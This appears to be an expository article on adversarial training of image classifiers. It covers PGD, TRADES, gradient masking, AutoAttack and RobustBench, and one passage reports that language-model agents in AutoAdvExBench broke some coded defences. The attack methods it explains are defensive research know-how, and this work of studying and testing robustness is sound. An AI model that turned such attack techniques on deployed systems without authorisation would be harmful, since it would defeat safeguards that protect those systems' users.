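# What makes adversarial training robust: stronger training attacks or better learned features

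## Adversarial training and two explanations of why it works

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model, most often a neural network that classifies images, on inputs that an attack has altered to make the model fail. It addresses a weakness of ordinary training, in which gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps until the loss (a measure of how wrong the network's answers are) is low on the training images. The trained network usually does well on new images of the same kind. But someone who knows the network can change every pixel of a new image by an amount too small to notice and make the network misclassify it, often with high confidence.

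Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example: an input altered within a stated limit so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked with a network that misread roughly 1% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. When they moved each pixel by a quarter of its range, in directions computed from the network itself, it misread 89.4%. (A quarter of the range is visible, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people still read them without trouble.)

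The limit is part of the threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. In most experiments on images, the attacker may change every pixel value, but none by more than a perturbation radius ε, for example 8/255 of the pixel range. In symbols, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the list of changes. Accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 50.0% of the test images correctly when a seven-step attack could use the network's own weights, and 64.2% when the attacker had to work out the changes on a separately trained copy.

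Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Each robust accuracy counts the images that one attack failed to break, so it is only an upper bound on the share that no allowed change would break. The gap between clean and robust accuracy has narrowed slowly since. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that serves as the common test. The best clean accuracy at the time was about 100%.

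### The objective and the attack inside it

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Mądry and colleagues put a worst case inside the average:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, and S the set of allowed changes. The inner maximization searches for the allowed change that most increases the current network's error on that image. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case error, averaged over images. Ordinary training is the special case in which S contains only "no change".

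Finding the exact inner maximum is computationally hard for a neural network, so practice relies on approximations. The standard one is projected gradient descent with K steps, or PGD-K. It starts from a random δ inside S and repeats one update K times:

δ ← proj_S( δ + α · sign( ∇_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ) )

Backpropagation computes the gradient ∇_δ L as it does in training, but the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The sign of the gradient at each pixel gives the direction that increases the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every pixel moves by the same step α (unless its gradient is exactly zero). The plus sign makes the update increase the loss, whereas training decreases it. The projection proj_S then brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is K = 10, α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. A single step of size ε from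 the unaltered image is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

From here on, "attack strength" means how close an attack comes to the worst allowed change. Taking more steps usually makes an attack stronger. Increasing ε is different because it enlarges the set of allowed changes, which makes the problem harder.

In the outer step, training holds the attack's perturbation δ fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights at the altered image. This may not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights can also change which perturbation is worst. Mądry and colleagues justify the step with Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at an exact maximizer gives a valid descent direction if the loss is continuously differentiable. Real networks do not meet this smoothness condition, and PGD finds only approximate maximizers. Mądry and colleagues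 still found that the loss under attack fell steadily in their experiments.

### TRADES

The most widely used variant changes the loss. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity: robust error equals clean error plus boundary error. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can push them across. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. In the notation of Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, the loss is

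L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x + δ), f(x) )

where f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second penalizes any change of answer nearby, whether or not the answer was right, so it needs no label. (The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.)

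The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The training attack used ten steps and the same step size and radius throughout.

### A linear classifier, worked by hand

A classifier with no hidden layers is simple enough to work through by hand. It multiplies each coordinate of the input x by the corresponding weight in w, adds the products, and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The true label y is also +1 or −1, so the margin y(w·x) is positive exactly when the answer is right. Suppose an input of class +1 has one coordinate of value 1 and 100 coordinates of value 0.1, and an input of class −1 has the same values with the signs reversed. Suppose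 also that the attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε = 0.2.

The attacker's best move is to push each coordinate the full 0.2 in whichever direction lowers the margin. That takes ε|wᵢ| off the margin for coordinate i, and ε‖w‖₁ in all, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. So

worst-case margin = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

If every coordinate has a weight of 1, the clean margin is 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11. The absolute weights sum to 101, so the attacker can reduce the margin by up to 0.2 × 101 = 20.2, to −9.2, and the classifier gives the wrong answer. If the first coordinate has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the clean margin is only 1, but the attacker can reduce it by at most 0.2, to 0.8. This classifier stays correct under attack despite its much smaller clean margin.

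The gradient of the loss with respect to the input points along −y·w, so a single sign step of size 0.2 reaches the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues observed this for logistic regression, and *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) extends it to linear models generally. Further PGD steps would exceed the limit, and the projection would return them to the same point. A stronger attack therefore adds nothing here, and the difference between −9.2 and 0.8 comes entirely from the weights.

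Suppose that no weight can exceed 1 in size (without a cap, doubling all the weights would double every margin) and that training maximizes the margin. Ordinary training then produces the all-ones classifier, since every weak coordinate adds a little to the margin. Adversarial training sets the weight of each weak coordinate to zero, because the coordinate adds 0.1 to the margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.2. It keeps only the coordinates whose values are larger than ε.

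In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove a noisy version of this. In their setting, one coordinate agrees with the label, say, 95% of the time, while many others are each only weakly correlated with the label but together predict it almost perfectly. The attacker can shift each coordinate by at least twice the average value of the weak ones, the same ratio as above. A standard linear classifier then gets more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training puts zero weight on all the weak coordinates and gets 95% clean and robust accuracy. Ignoring the weak coordinates lowers clean accuracy because they carry real information about the label, a loss that the paper-and-pencil example doesn't show.

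### Two explanations

One explanation of why adversarial training works comes from the min-max objective. If the inner maximum is exact for an input and the loss there is small, no allowed change to that input can fool the network. A training attack that gets closer to the true maximum should therefore bring the network closer to that guarantee. This view, the attack explanation, attributes gains in robustness to solving the inner problem better. Mądry and colleagues accordingly advise practitioners to "use the strongest possible adversary", and Zhang and colleagues also expect a more exhaustive inner search to give a better defence.

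An early control experiment supports this explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as their attack. Those networks still misread 86.2% or 90.4% of attacked digits, depending on the kind of noise, while a network trained on gradient-sign examples misread 17.9%. In the linear example, random shifts of ±0.2 on 101 coordinates mostly cancel. They typically move the all-ones margin by about 2 (0.2 times the square root of 101), while the attacker moves it by 20.2, so noise almost never produces an example that the classifier gets wrong. The 17.9% is limited evidence of robustness, though, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

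According to the feature explanation, robustness improves because of which features the network learns to rely on. Training against attacks is one way to stop a network from relying on features weakly correlated with the label, but other ways may work as well or better. A small experiment by Tsipras and colleagues supports this. They took a linear classifier that separates fives from sevens, ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label, and trained it without attacks on only the best-correlated ones. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier. However, this was a linear model on two digits, and someone had to choose the pixels. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a deep network trained on photographs.

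The attack explanation alone does not account for the results of Mądry and colleagues either. They kept the attack the same, doubled the size of their MNIST network several times, and found that the loss under attack fell as the network grew. Their smallest networks learned the task with ordinary training but gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. A good inner search does not help a network that cannot represent a robust solution. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests, but does not prove, that PGD already finds about as high a loss as gradient-based methods can. If so, the attack explanation itself implies that stronger training attacks will soon stop improving robustness, and that later gains must come from something else.

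### What causes a gain, and where the robustness resides

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing two questions. The first is which change to the training procedure raised the robust accuracy. The second is where the robustness is located in the trained network, for instance in the representation (the activations it computes before the final decision layer) or in the decision layer itself.

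The linear example separates the two explanations. Suppose the training attack starts from the clean input and takes a single step of 0.05, while the real attacker can still move each coordinate by up to 0.2. Each weak coordinate now adds 0.1 to the margin and loses only 0.05 to the training attack, so training keeps them all. The margin is 5.95 under the training attack but −9.2 under the real one. If the training attack takes three such steps, each weak coordinate loses 0.15, which is more than it adds. Training then drops the weak coordinates, and the margin under the real attack rises to 0.8. A fourth step makes the training attack exact but doesn't change the result. The stronger training attack caused this gain, since everything else stayed the same.

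If we return to the weak one-step attack and delete the 100 weak coordinates from the data, training puts its weight on the one remaining coordinate, and the real worst case is again 0.8. The classifier is the same as before and robust for the same reason, but this time a change to the data produced it.

Tsipras and colleagues found that in adversarially trained networks, the pixels that most affect the loss line up with edges and other visible structure, whereas in standard networks they look like noise. This is good evidence that the two kinds of network use different features, but looking inside a robust network cannot show whether a stronger attack, more data or a larger model would be the best way to get more of the useful features.

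Changing the training attack generally changes the learned features too, because each training step updates the weights using the gradient of the loss at x + δ, where δ is the perturbation the attack produces. A different δ gives a different gradient, and so different weights. The training attack isn't used at test time, so any benefit it brought must have passed into the weights. The robustness from a single training run can therefore be due to both the attack and the features.

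### Two experiments that can tell the causes apart

Many published comparisons change several things at once. When Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, they reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. But TRADES had changed the loss that trains the weights, the loss that the attack maximizes, and the number of attack steps (ten instead of seven). Gowal and colleagues later trained both methods with the same architecture, ten attack steps and the same stopping rule, and tested them with a stronger set of attacks. TRADES reached 51.9% and Mądry's method 50.8%. When both methods used cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, for the attack, training the weights with the TRADES loss gave 52.8%. So in that setting the advantage came from the loss on the weights, and TRADES's own attack, if anything, slightly reduced accuracy. With extra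 training images, TRADES's own attack gave better results than the cross-entropy attack.

A clean test of the attack explanation varies the training attack and holds the data, the network, the loss on the weights, the radius ε and the final test fixed. Gowal and colleagues did this by varying the number of attack steps, K, from 1 to 16. They also adapted the step size to K, so the attack could travel at most 10/255 in total with four steps but over 28/255 with sixteen. The allowed range is 16/255 from edge to edge, so four steps cannot cross it. Step count and reach both contribute to attack strength, so the experiment still largely tests whether stronger attacks help, but it does not isolate the effect of step count. Ten repeats of their ten-step baseline also varied by about a quarter of a point (one standard deviation, presumably), so very small differences are hard to interpret. The training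 runs were matched on passes over the data but not on computation, since every extra attack step requires another pass through the network.

The complementary experiment fixes the training attack and varies the network and data, so a change in the attack procedure cannot explain any rise in robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues kept PGD-10 while they changed the size of the network and the number of extra images. Bartoldson and colleagues did the same on a far larger scale, with ten attack steps of 2/255 and the TRADES loss at β = 5 throughout. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, from generators of seven quality levels.

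However, a fixed attack procedure may not be equally strong against every network. Ten steps may come closer to the worst case on one network than on another, and a larger or better-trained network could make damaging perturbations easier to find while also being harder to fool. One can check this by running a much stronger attack on each finished network and measuring how far accuracy drops below its value under the training attack. Even then, the experiment changes features only indirectly, by varying data and network size. The pixel selection of Tsipras and colleagues acts on features directly, so it is useful evidence despite being so small.

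Both designs give reliable results only if the final test is reliable. Gowal and colleagues compared two training attacks that differed only in the loss they maximized. Under a 40-step test attack, the network trained with the margin loss (the gap between the best wrong class and the right one) scored higher than the one trained with cross-entropy, 54.7% to 53.9%. Under their stronger set of attacks it scored lower, 48.8% to 50.8%, so the 40-step test alone would have favored the wrong training attack. They attributed the reversal to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead the attacks that use them.

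## How researchers test whether robustness lasts

A network's true robust accuracy is the share of test images on which no allowed change produces a wrong answer. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in *RobustBench* that computing it is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so exact methods become impractical as networks grow. Researchers compute upper and lower bounds instead.

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may break more images. A certificate proves that no allowed change to a given image alters the answer, so certificates give a lower bound. For a linear classifier, the worst-case margin works as a certificate, because no attacker can succeed while y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁ is positive. One attack step also reaches that worst case, so the two bounds are equal for linear classifiers. In a deep network, certification methods generally have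 to overestimate what the attacker can do at each layer, and the overestimates accumulate. Certified accuracy is therefore often far below the true robust accuracy, especially when the network wasn't trained with certification.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard maintained by Croce and colleagues, includes a small five-layer CIFAR-10 network whose training made it easy to verify. Its robust accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and a proof guarantees at least 32.24%, so a future attack could make it misclassify at most 40 more of the 10,000 test images. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The top network on the leaderboard has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the leaderboard lists no certificate for it.

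For the networks people care about most, the evidence of robustness is that the attacks tried so far have failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack refutes a defence, while a defender would have to show that none exists. The practical standard is durable robustness, meaning robust accuracy that holds when the evaluating attack is stronger than the training attack or adapted to the defence.

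### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Robust accuracy most often turns out too high because of gradient masking, which hides the inputs that fool a model without removing them.

The linear example shows how easily this happens. The classifier with every weight equal to 1 has a clean margin of 11 and a worst-case margin of −9.2. Suppose each coordinate is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to a coordinate almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its random starting point. The margin stays near 11 and the classifier looks robust, but an attacker who subtracts 0.2 from every coordinate still lowers the margin to −9.2. An attacker can find this attack by applying the rounding when computing the output and ignoring it when computing the gradient.

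This trick is the simplest case of what Athalye and colleagues call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. They also used two techniques for defences that obstruct gradients in other ways. If a defence transforms the input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it runs the input through a long optimization loop that makes gradients explode or vanish, the attacker searches over a different variable that avoids this problem.

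They tried these techniques on nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference, whose designers all claimed resistance to an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on obstructed gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh, cutting accuracy to 55%. The seventh's designers had tested it on the easier MNIST digits. Several of the seven were originally combined with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence without it. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One kept only 15% accuracy, at about half the usual radius. The other, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47%, so the new attacks did no better than the original twenty-step test.

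Masking can also arise unintentionally. Adversarial training lowers the loss at whatever point the training attack reaches. Changes to the weights can do this by making the images around x hard to misclassify, or by reshaping the loss surface so that the attack stops at an image the model still classifies correctly. The training loss can be equally low in both cases. Catastrophic overfitting, a risk when the training attack takes only one step, is an extreme form of the second. Higher robust accuracy under the training attack may therefore not reflect a real gain in robustness, so it cannot settle whether the attack or the learned features made the model more robust.

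Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which cannot use the network's gradients, beat white-box attacks, which can. An attacker with more information should never do worse.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
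- Random sampling, with say 100,000 tries per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger radius ε does not make the attack succeed more often.

Any one of these signs is good reason to distrust a result, but their absence is much weaker evidence that the result is sound. Athalye and colleagues said that the signs may not cover every case, but researchers came to treat the list as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this practice, mainly for defences that inject random noise into the network.

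### More steps, and steps of the right size

The easiest way to strengthen a test is to run the same attack for longer, and logit squeezing shows why this matters. In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) noticed that adversarial training shrinks a network's logits (the raw class scores before they become probabilities) and shrinks its gradients even more. They tried to get the same effect without adversarial examples, by penalizing large logits and adding random noise to the training images. If this had worked, it would have been strong evidence that robustness doesn't require a training attack.

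At first it seemed to work. On CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of PGD with a margin loss, their network scored 49.73% and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues 46.90%. Then they increased the number of steps on their own network:

| Steps of PGD | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

More than a sixth of the measured robustness disappeared, and the ranking reversed. The network of Mądry and colleagues still has 44.04% on RobustBench, against four attacks instead of one. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their network is weaker under strong attacks, but they describe the fall as slight and argue that the network does not mask gradients. Their network passed one of the five checks, because PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.00% when the limit on changes was removed. Evidently, a network can pass that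 check and still lose nine points to a more persistent attack.

Restarts, which repeat the attack from new random starting points, mattered much less here. Nine restarts lowered the same network's accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86% under a cross-entropy attack. Restarts help when an attack gets stuck at one of many separate peaks of the loss, while extra steps help when it is still climbing. It seems the 20-step attack was mostly still climbing, although the two experiments used different losses, so they aren't strictly comparable. A careful evaluator keeps adding steps until accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used 100 to 10,000 steps.

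A multi-step attack can also be weaker than a single-step one if its step size is too small. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* that ten-step PGD did less damage than a single gradient-sign step, which looks like the first warning sign. They then varied the step size on a small network that flags malicious network traffic, and measured accuracy averaged over radii from 0 to 0.30, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Accuracy was 0.713 under the single-step attack. Under the ten-step attack, it was 0.776 with a step size of 0.005, 0.761 with 0.01, 0.724 with 0.02, 0.679 with 0.05 and 0.674 with 0.10.

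Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, while the single step moves it straight to the limit of 0.30. The network's gradients were not at fault. Rajhans and Khawarev blame the projection step and consider the problem specific to normalized tabular data, but the arithmetic is the same for pixels. These are single runs on one small network, so differences in the third decimal mean little, but the trend is clear enough. "PGD-10" describes an attack's strength only when the step size is also given, whether the attack is used for training or testing.

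### Another loss

An attack's success also depends on which loss it tries to increase. Cross-entropy rises whenever the probability of the right class falls. An attack can therefore increase it by spreading probability over many wrong classes, but the model's answer doesn't change unless one of them becomes more probable than the right class. A margin loss avoids this problem by targeting the most probable wrong class.

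On most networks, it makes little difference whether the attack uses cross-entropy or the margin. The network of Mądry and colleagues scores 45.84% under 20 steps on cross-entropy and 46.90% under 20 steps on the margin. The choice can matter much more for networks trained with label smoothing, which replaces fully certain target labels with less certain ones. In the most extreme case Shafahi and colleagues found, such a network scored 46.82% under the cross-entropy attack and 19.27% under the margin attack with the same number of steps. If it had been tested only with cross-entropy, it would have seemed to match adversarial training.

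A large network trained with MART also proved less robust under stronger attacks. MART is a variant of adversarial training whose loss treats images the network already misclassifies differently from the rest. Gowal and colleagues used it to train a network of 267 million parameters with extra images, and measured 71.08% robust accuracy under PGD-20. Their stronger suite of attacks reduced this to 60.63%. The suite first ran a self-tuning version of PGD twice, once on cross-entropy and once on a margin-type loss, each time for 100 steps with five restarts. It then ran 200 steps, with ten restarts, of an attack that aims at particular wrong classes. Because the suite changed the steps, restarts and losses together, the ten-point drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

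A drop of that size is unusual for adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues trained a network of the same architecture with TRADES and no extra images, and its score fell from 58.22% under a 40-step attack to 57.14% under the suite. MART doesn't always mask gradients badly, either. On a smaller network without extra images, it scored 51.93% under the suite, level with TRADES. Gowal and colleagues describe the masking as moderate and call the large network an extreme case. Because masking comes in degrees, a network can have real robustness and still have an inflated score.

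### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A defence's designer can get any of the choices described so far (steps, step size, restarts, loss) wrong, and may be tempted to stop testing once the result looks good. To remove these choices, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

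The first attack is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size, which it halves when progress stalls. This deals with badly set steps.

The second attack uses the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. This loss divides the gap between the logits of the right class and a wrong one by the spread among the top few logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 doesn't change the network's answers, but it can push the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. The ratio stays the same, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

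The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius. It still needs usable gradients, but a misleading loss hinders it less.

The fourth, Square Attack, is the component that catches gradient masking, because it uses no gradients. It alters random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it brings the network closer to misclassifying the image.

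Croce and Hein use a mixture of attacks because on some classifiers one attack fails badly while another works, and because even attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. Talluri (2026), an independent researcher, writes in *AUTO-ART*, a review of the evaluation literature, that AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than previously reported for all but one of more than 50 defences, often by over ten points.

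How much each part of AutoAttack contributes depends on the network. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with parts switched off. On three ordinary robust networks, the two PGD-based attacks accounted for practically all the successes. On one of these networks, they succeeded on 32.2% of images, and adding FAB and Square Attack left this at 32.2% while raising the average number of passes through the network from 1,440 to 6,683 per image. On a fourth network, whose defence relied on masking gradients, the two PGD attacks succeeded on 75.6% of images, FAB added nothing, and Square Attack raised the figure to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues conclude that the full set isn't worth the extra computation for networks that don't mask gradients. That is reasonable for a network that is already well understood, but researchers testing a new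 defence don't yet know whether it masks gradients, and Square Attack is the part of the test that would reveal it.

RobustBench has made this test the common standard. Croce and colleagues rerun AutoAttack themselves on the networks that people submit, and the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy measured for each network under any attack, whoever ran it. Three defences, two of them from the leading conferences ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020, have less than 0.3% robust accuracy, barely better than a network with no defence.

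Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers from the leaderboard if their gradients are zero, they behave randomly, or they run an optimization loop on each input. Athalye and colleagues had exploited much the same properties, and no standardized attack handles them reliably. The exclusions keep the rankings trustworthy but leave out whole families of defences. Ordinary adversarial training produces classifiers with none of these properties, so its results are among the better-tested ones.

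### Gradient-free and transferred attacks

Even within these rules, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The set of winners changes abruptly as the input changes, which makes the gradients unreliable. The defence's reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.50%. Square Attack, which is black-box, lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the white-box gradient attacks had run, which is the second warning sign. Croce and colleagues therefore ran Square Attack again with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Another evaluation, cited by RobustBench, reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defence to 0.16%. AutoAttack now issues a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the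 gradient attacks.

Gradient masking can defeat even an attack that doesn't use the model's own gradients, if the attack estimates them from the model's outputs. Rajhans and Khawarev tested this kind of attack on XGBoost, a classifier made of many decision trees, using a set of phishing URLs. XGBoost's output changes in steps and is flat almost everywhere. The black-box attack ZOO estimates gradients by slightly changing each input feature and measuring the change in output, so where the output is flat, its estimate is zero. Average accuracy under ZOO was 0.980, nearly the same as the 0.981 on clean inputs. Under Square Attack, which doesn't estimate gradients, it fell to 0.362.

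Researchers can also compute the attack on another network and use it against the defended one. This works well when a defence adds to an existing robust network, because the original network usually has clean gradients and similar weaknesses. Three entries near the top of RobustBench are defences of this kind. Two use MeanSparse, which alters a trained network's internal features, and one adds a block called a stable neural ODE.

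| Addition | Original network, best known attack | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on the fourth-ranked network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

A transferred attack lowered the last figure, and PGD with BPDA lowered the other two. Under AutoAttack alone, the addition had seemed to make each network more robust than the original. Under these better attacks, each modified network was still robust, but slightly less so than the original.

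On the rest of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard (in a copy from April 2026), excluding k-winners-take-all, the best known attack lowers accuracy by at most 0.4 points more than AutoAttack does. Some of these gaps may be small only because mid-ranked networks attract little attention and nobody has tried very hard to break them. The network from Mądry and colleagues is better evidence because so many people have attacked it. Its measured robust accuracy has fallen by less than two points since their own twenty-step test in 2017. In 2021, Croce and colleagues found that the two best attacks on it differed by 0.03 points.

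### Adaptive attacks, and attempts to automate them

The most demanding test is an adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs for a particular defence. The evaluator studies how the defence works, guesses which part defeats ordinary attacks, and builds an attack that avoids or exploits that part. BPDA is a tool for this, but the evaluator still has to decide which layer to replace on the backward pass and what to replace it with.

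By 2020 most designers of defences knew that they should test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence, and tried to do so. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and broke them all, although each had come with some kind of adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and need careful tuning to each defence. This is uncomfortable because the quality of the evidence then depends on the attacker's skill and motivation, and the first attacker is normally the person who built the defence.

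Several groups have tried to automate at least part of this work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) starts from AutoAttack's components and searches automatically for a good combination, whereas Croce and Hein chose theirs by hand. The result is a stronger standard test, but the search can only combine attacks that someone has already supplied.

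*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested language models on a different task, reading a defence's code and working out what is wrong with it. Their agent broke 75% of the defences that people had written as exercises, but only 13% of those in real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the real defences but, oddly, only 54% of the exercises. These figures describe the language models of early 2025, so they are weak evidence about what such agents can do today. Even so, given the 21% result, Tramèr and colleagues' "cannot" now looks too strong for at least some defences.

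Talluri's review collects other recent results on what fixed tests overlook. In one, an attack that splits the margin loss into its separate terms beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Splitting the loss helped because the gradient of one term had been overwhelming the gradient of the other. Another result concerns diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean up each input before classification. Its apparent robustness collapsed once attackers computed the gradients through the generator correctly and sampled its randomness properly. A third result, from 2025, is more directly relevant to adversarial training. TRADES itself can mask gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight β, so a training method's good general record doesn't guarantee that a particular run is robust.

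Talluri also offers a tool that screens networks for gradient masking before the compute-heavy attacks begin, and reports that 92% of the configurations it flagged did mask their gradients. That figure comes from the tool's own developer, and it doesn't show how many masked networks the screen missed, which matters most to an evaluator.

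## Training against single-step attacks and why it fails

Multi-step attacks make adversarial training slow. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a CIFAR-10 network in 1.2 hours without an attack, 2.9 hours against a one-step attack and 9.1 hours against a seven-step attack. Single-step training is faster, but the resulting networks often have no robustness to stronger attacks. This failure is good evidence for the attack explanation, and it supports an argument that training needs some minimum attack strength. As described above, training can lower its loss either by making the network robust or by masking its gradients so that the attack fails. Since the loss can be equally low either way, gradient descent can arrive at either outcome. A weak attack is easy to defeat by masking because it uses the gradient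 at only one or two points, whereas an attack that gets close to the worst case leaves only the robust outcome. If this argument is right, training below some attack strength produces robustness only by luck.

### One step, and label leaking

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the loss near an image as a straight line:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x)

Here ℓ(x) is the loss at image x, and ∇ℓ(x) is its gradient with respect to the pixels. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the right-hand side is largest when every pixel moves the full ε in the direction of its gradient, so δ = ε · sign(∇ℓ(x)). FGSM therefore solves the approximate problem exactly, as Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) note in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*. How well it solves the real problem depends on how much the loss surface curves. One step was enough for the earlier linear classifier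 because its margin changes linearly. A deep network's loss surface can curve, and training can change how much it curves.

The gradient used in a single-step attack depends on the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. A network can learn to use this information and then classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio called this effect label leaking in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They recommended building the training examples without the true label, for instance by pushing the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

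Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, give a clear example of how misleading a one-step test can be. They tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM, and another trained with PGD-10, at several radii:

| Test radius | FGSM-trained, one-step test | FGSM-trained, PGD test | PGD-trained, one-step test | PGD-trained, PGD test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
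| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |

Any change allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 5/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Yet the FGSM-trained network's one-step accuracy more than doubles from 3/255 to 5/255. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. The network has a low loss in the narrow region where a step of fixed size lands and a high loss elsewhere.

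*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) traced the failure of single-step training to sharp curvature in the loss near the images, which makes the gradient there a poor guide for finding strong attacks. Networks trained on single-step attacks resisted the same attack at test time, but failed if the attacker first took a small random step away from the image. Perturbations computed on other, undefended networks also fooled them.

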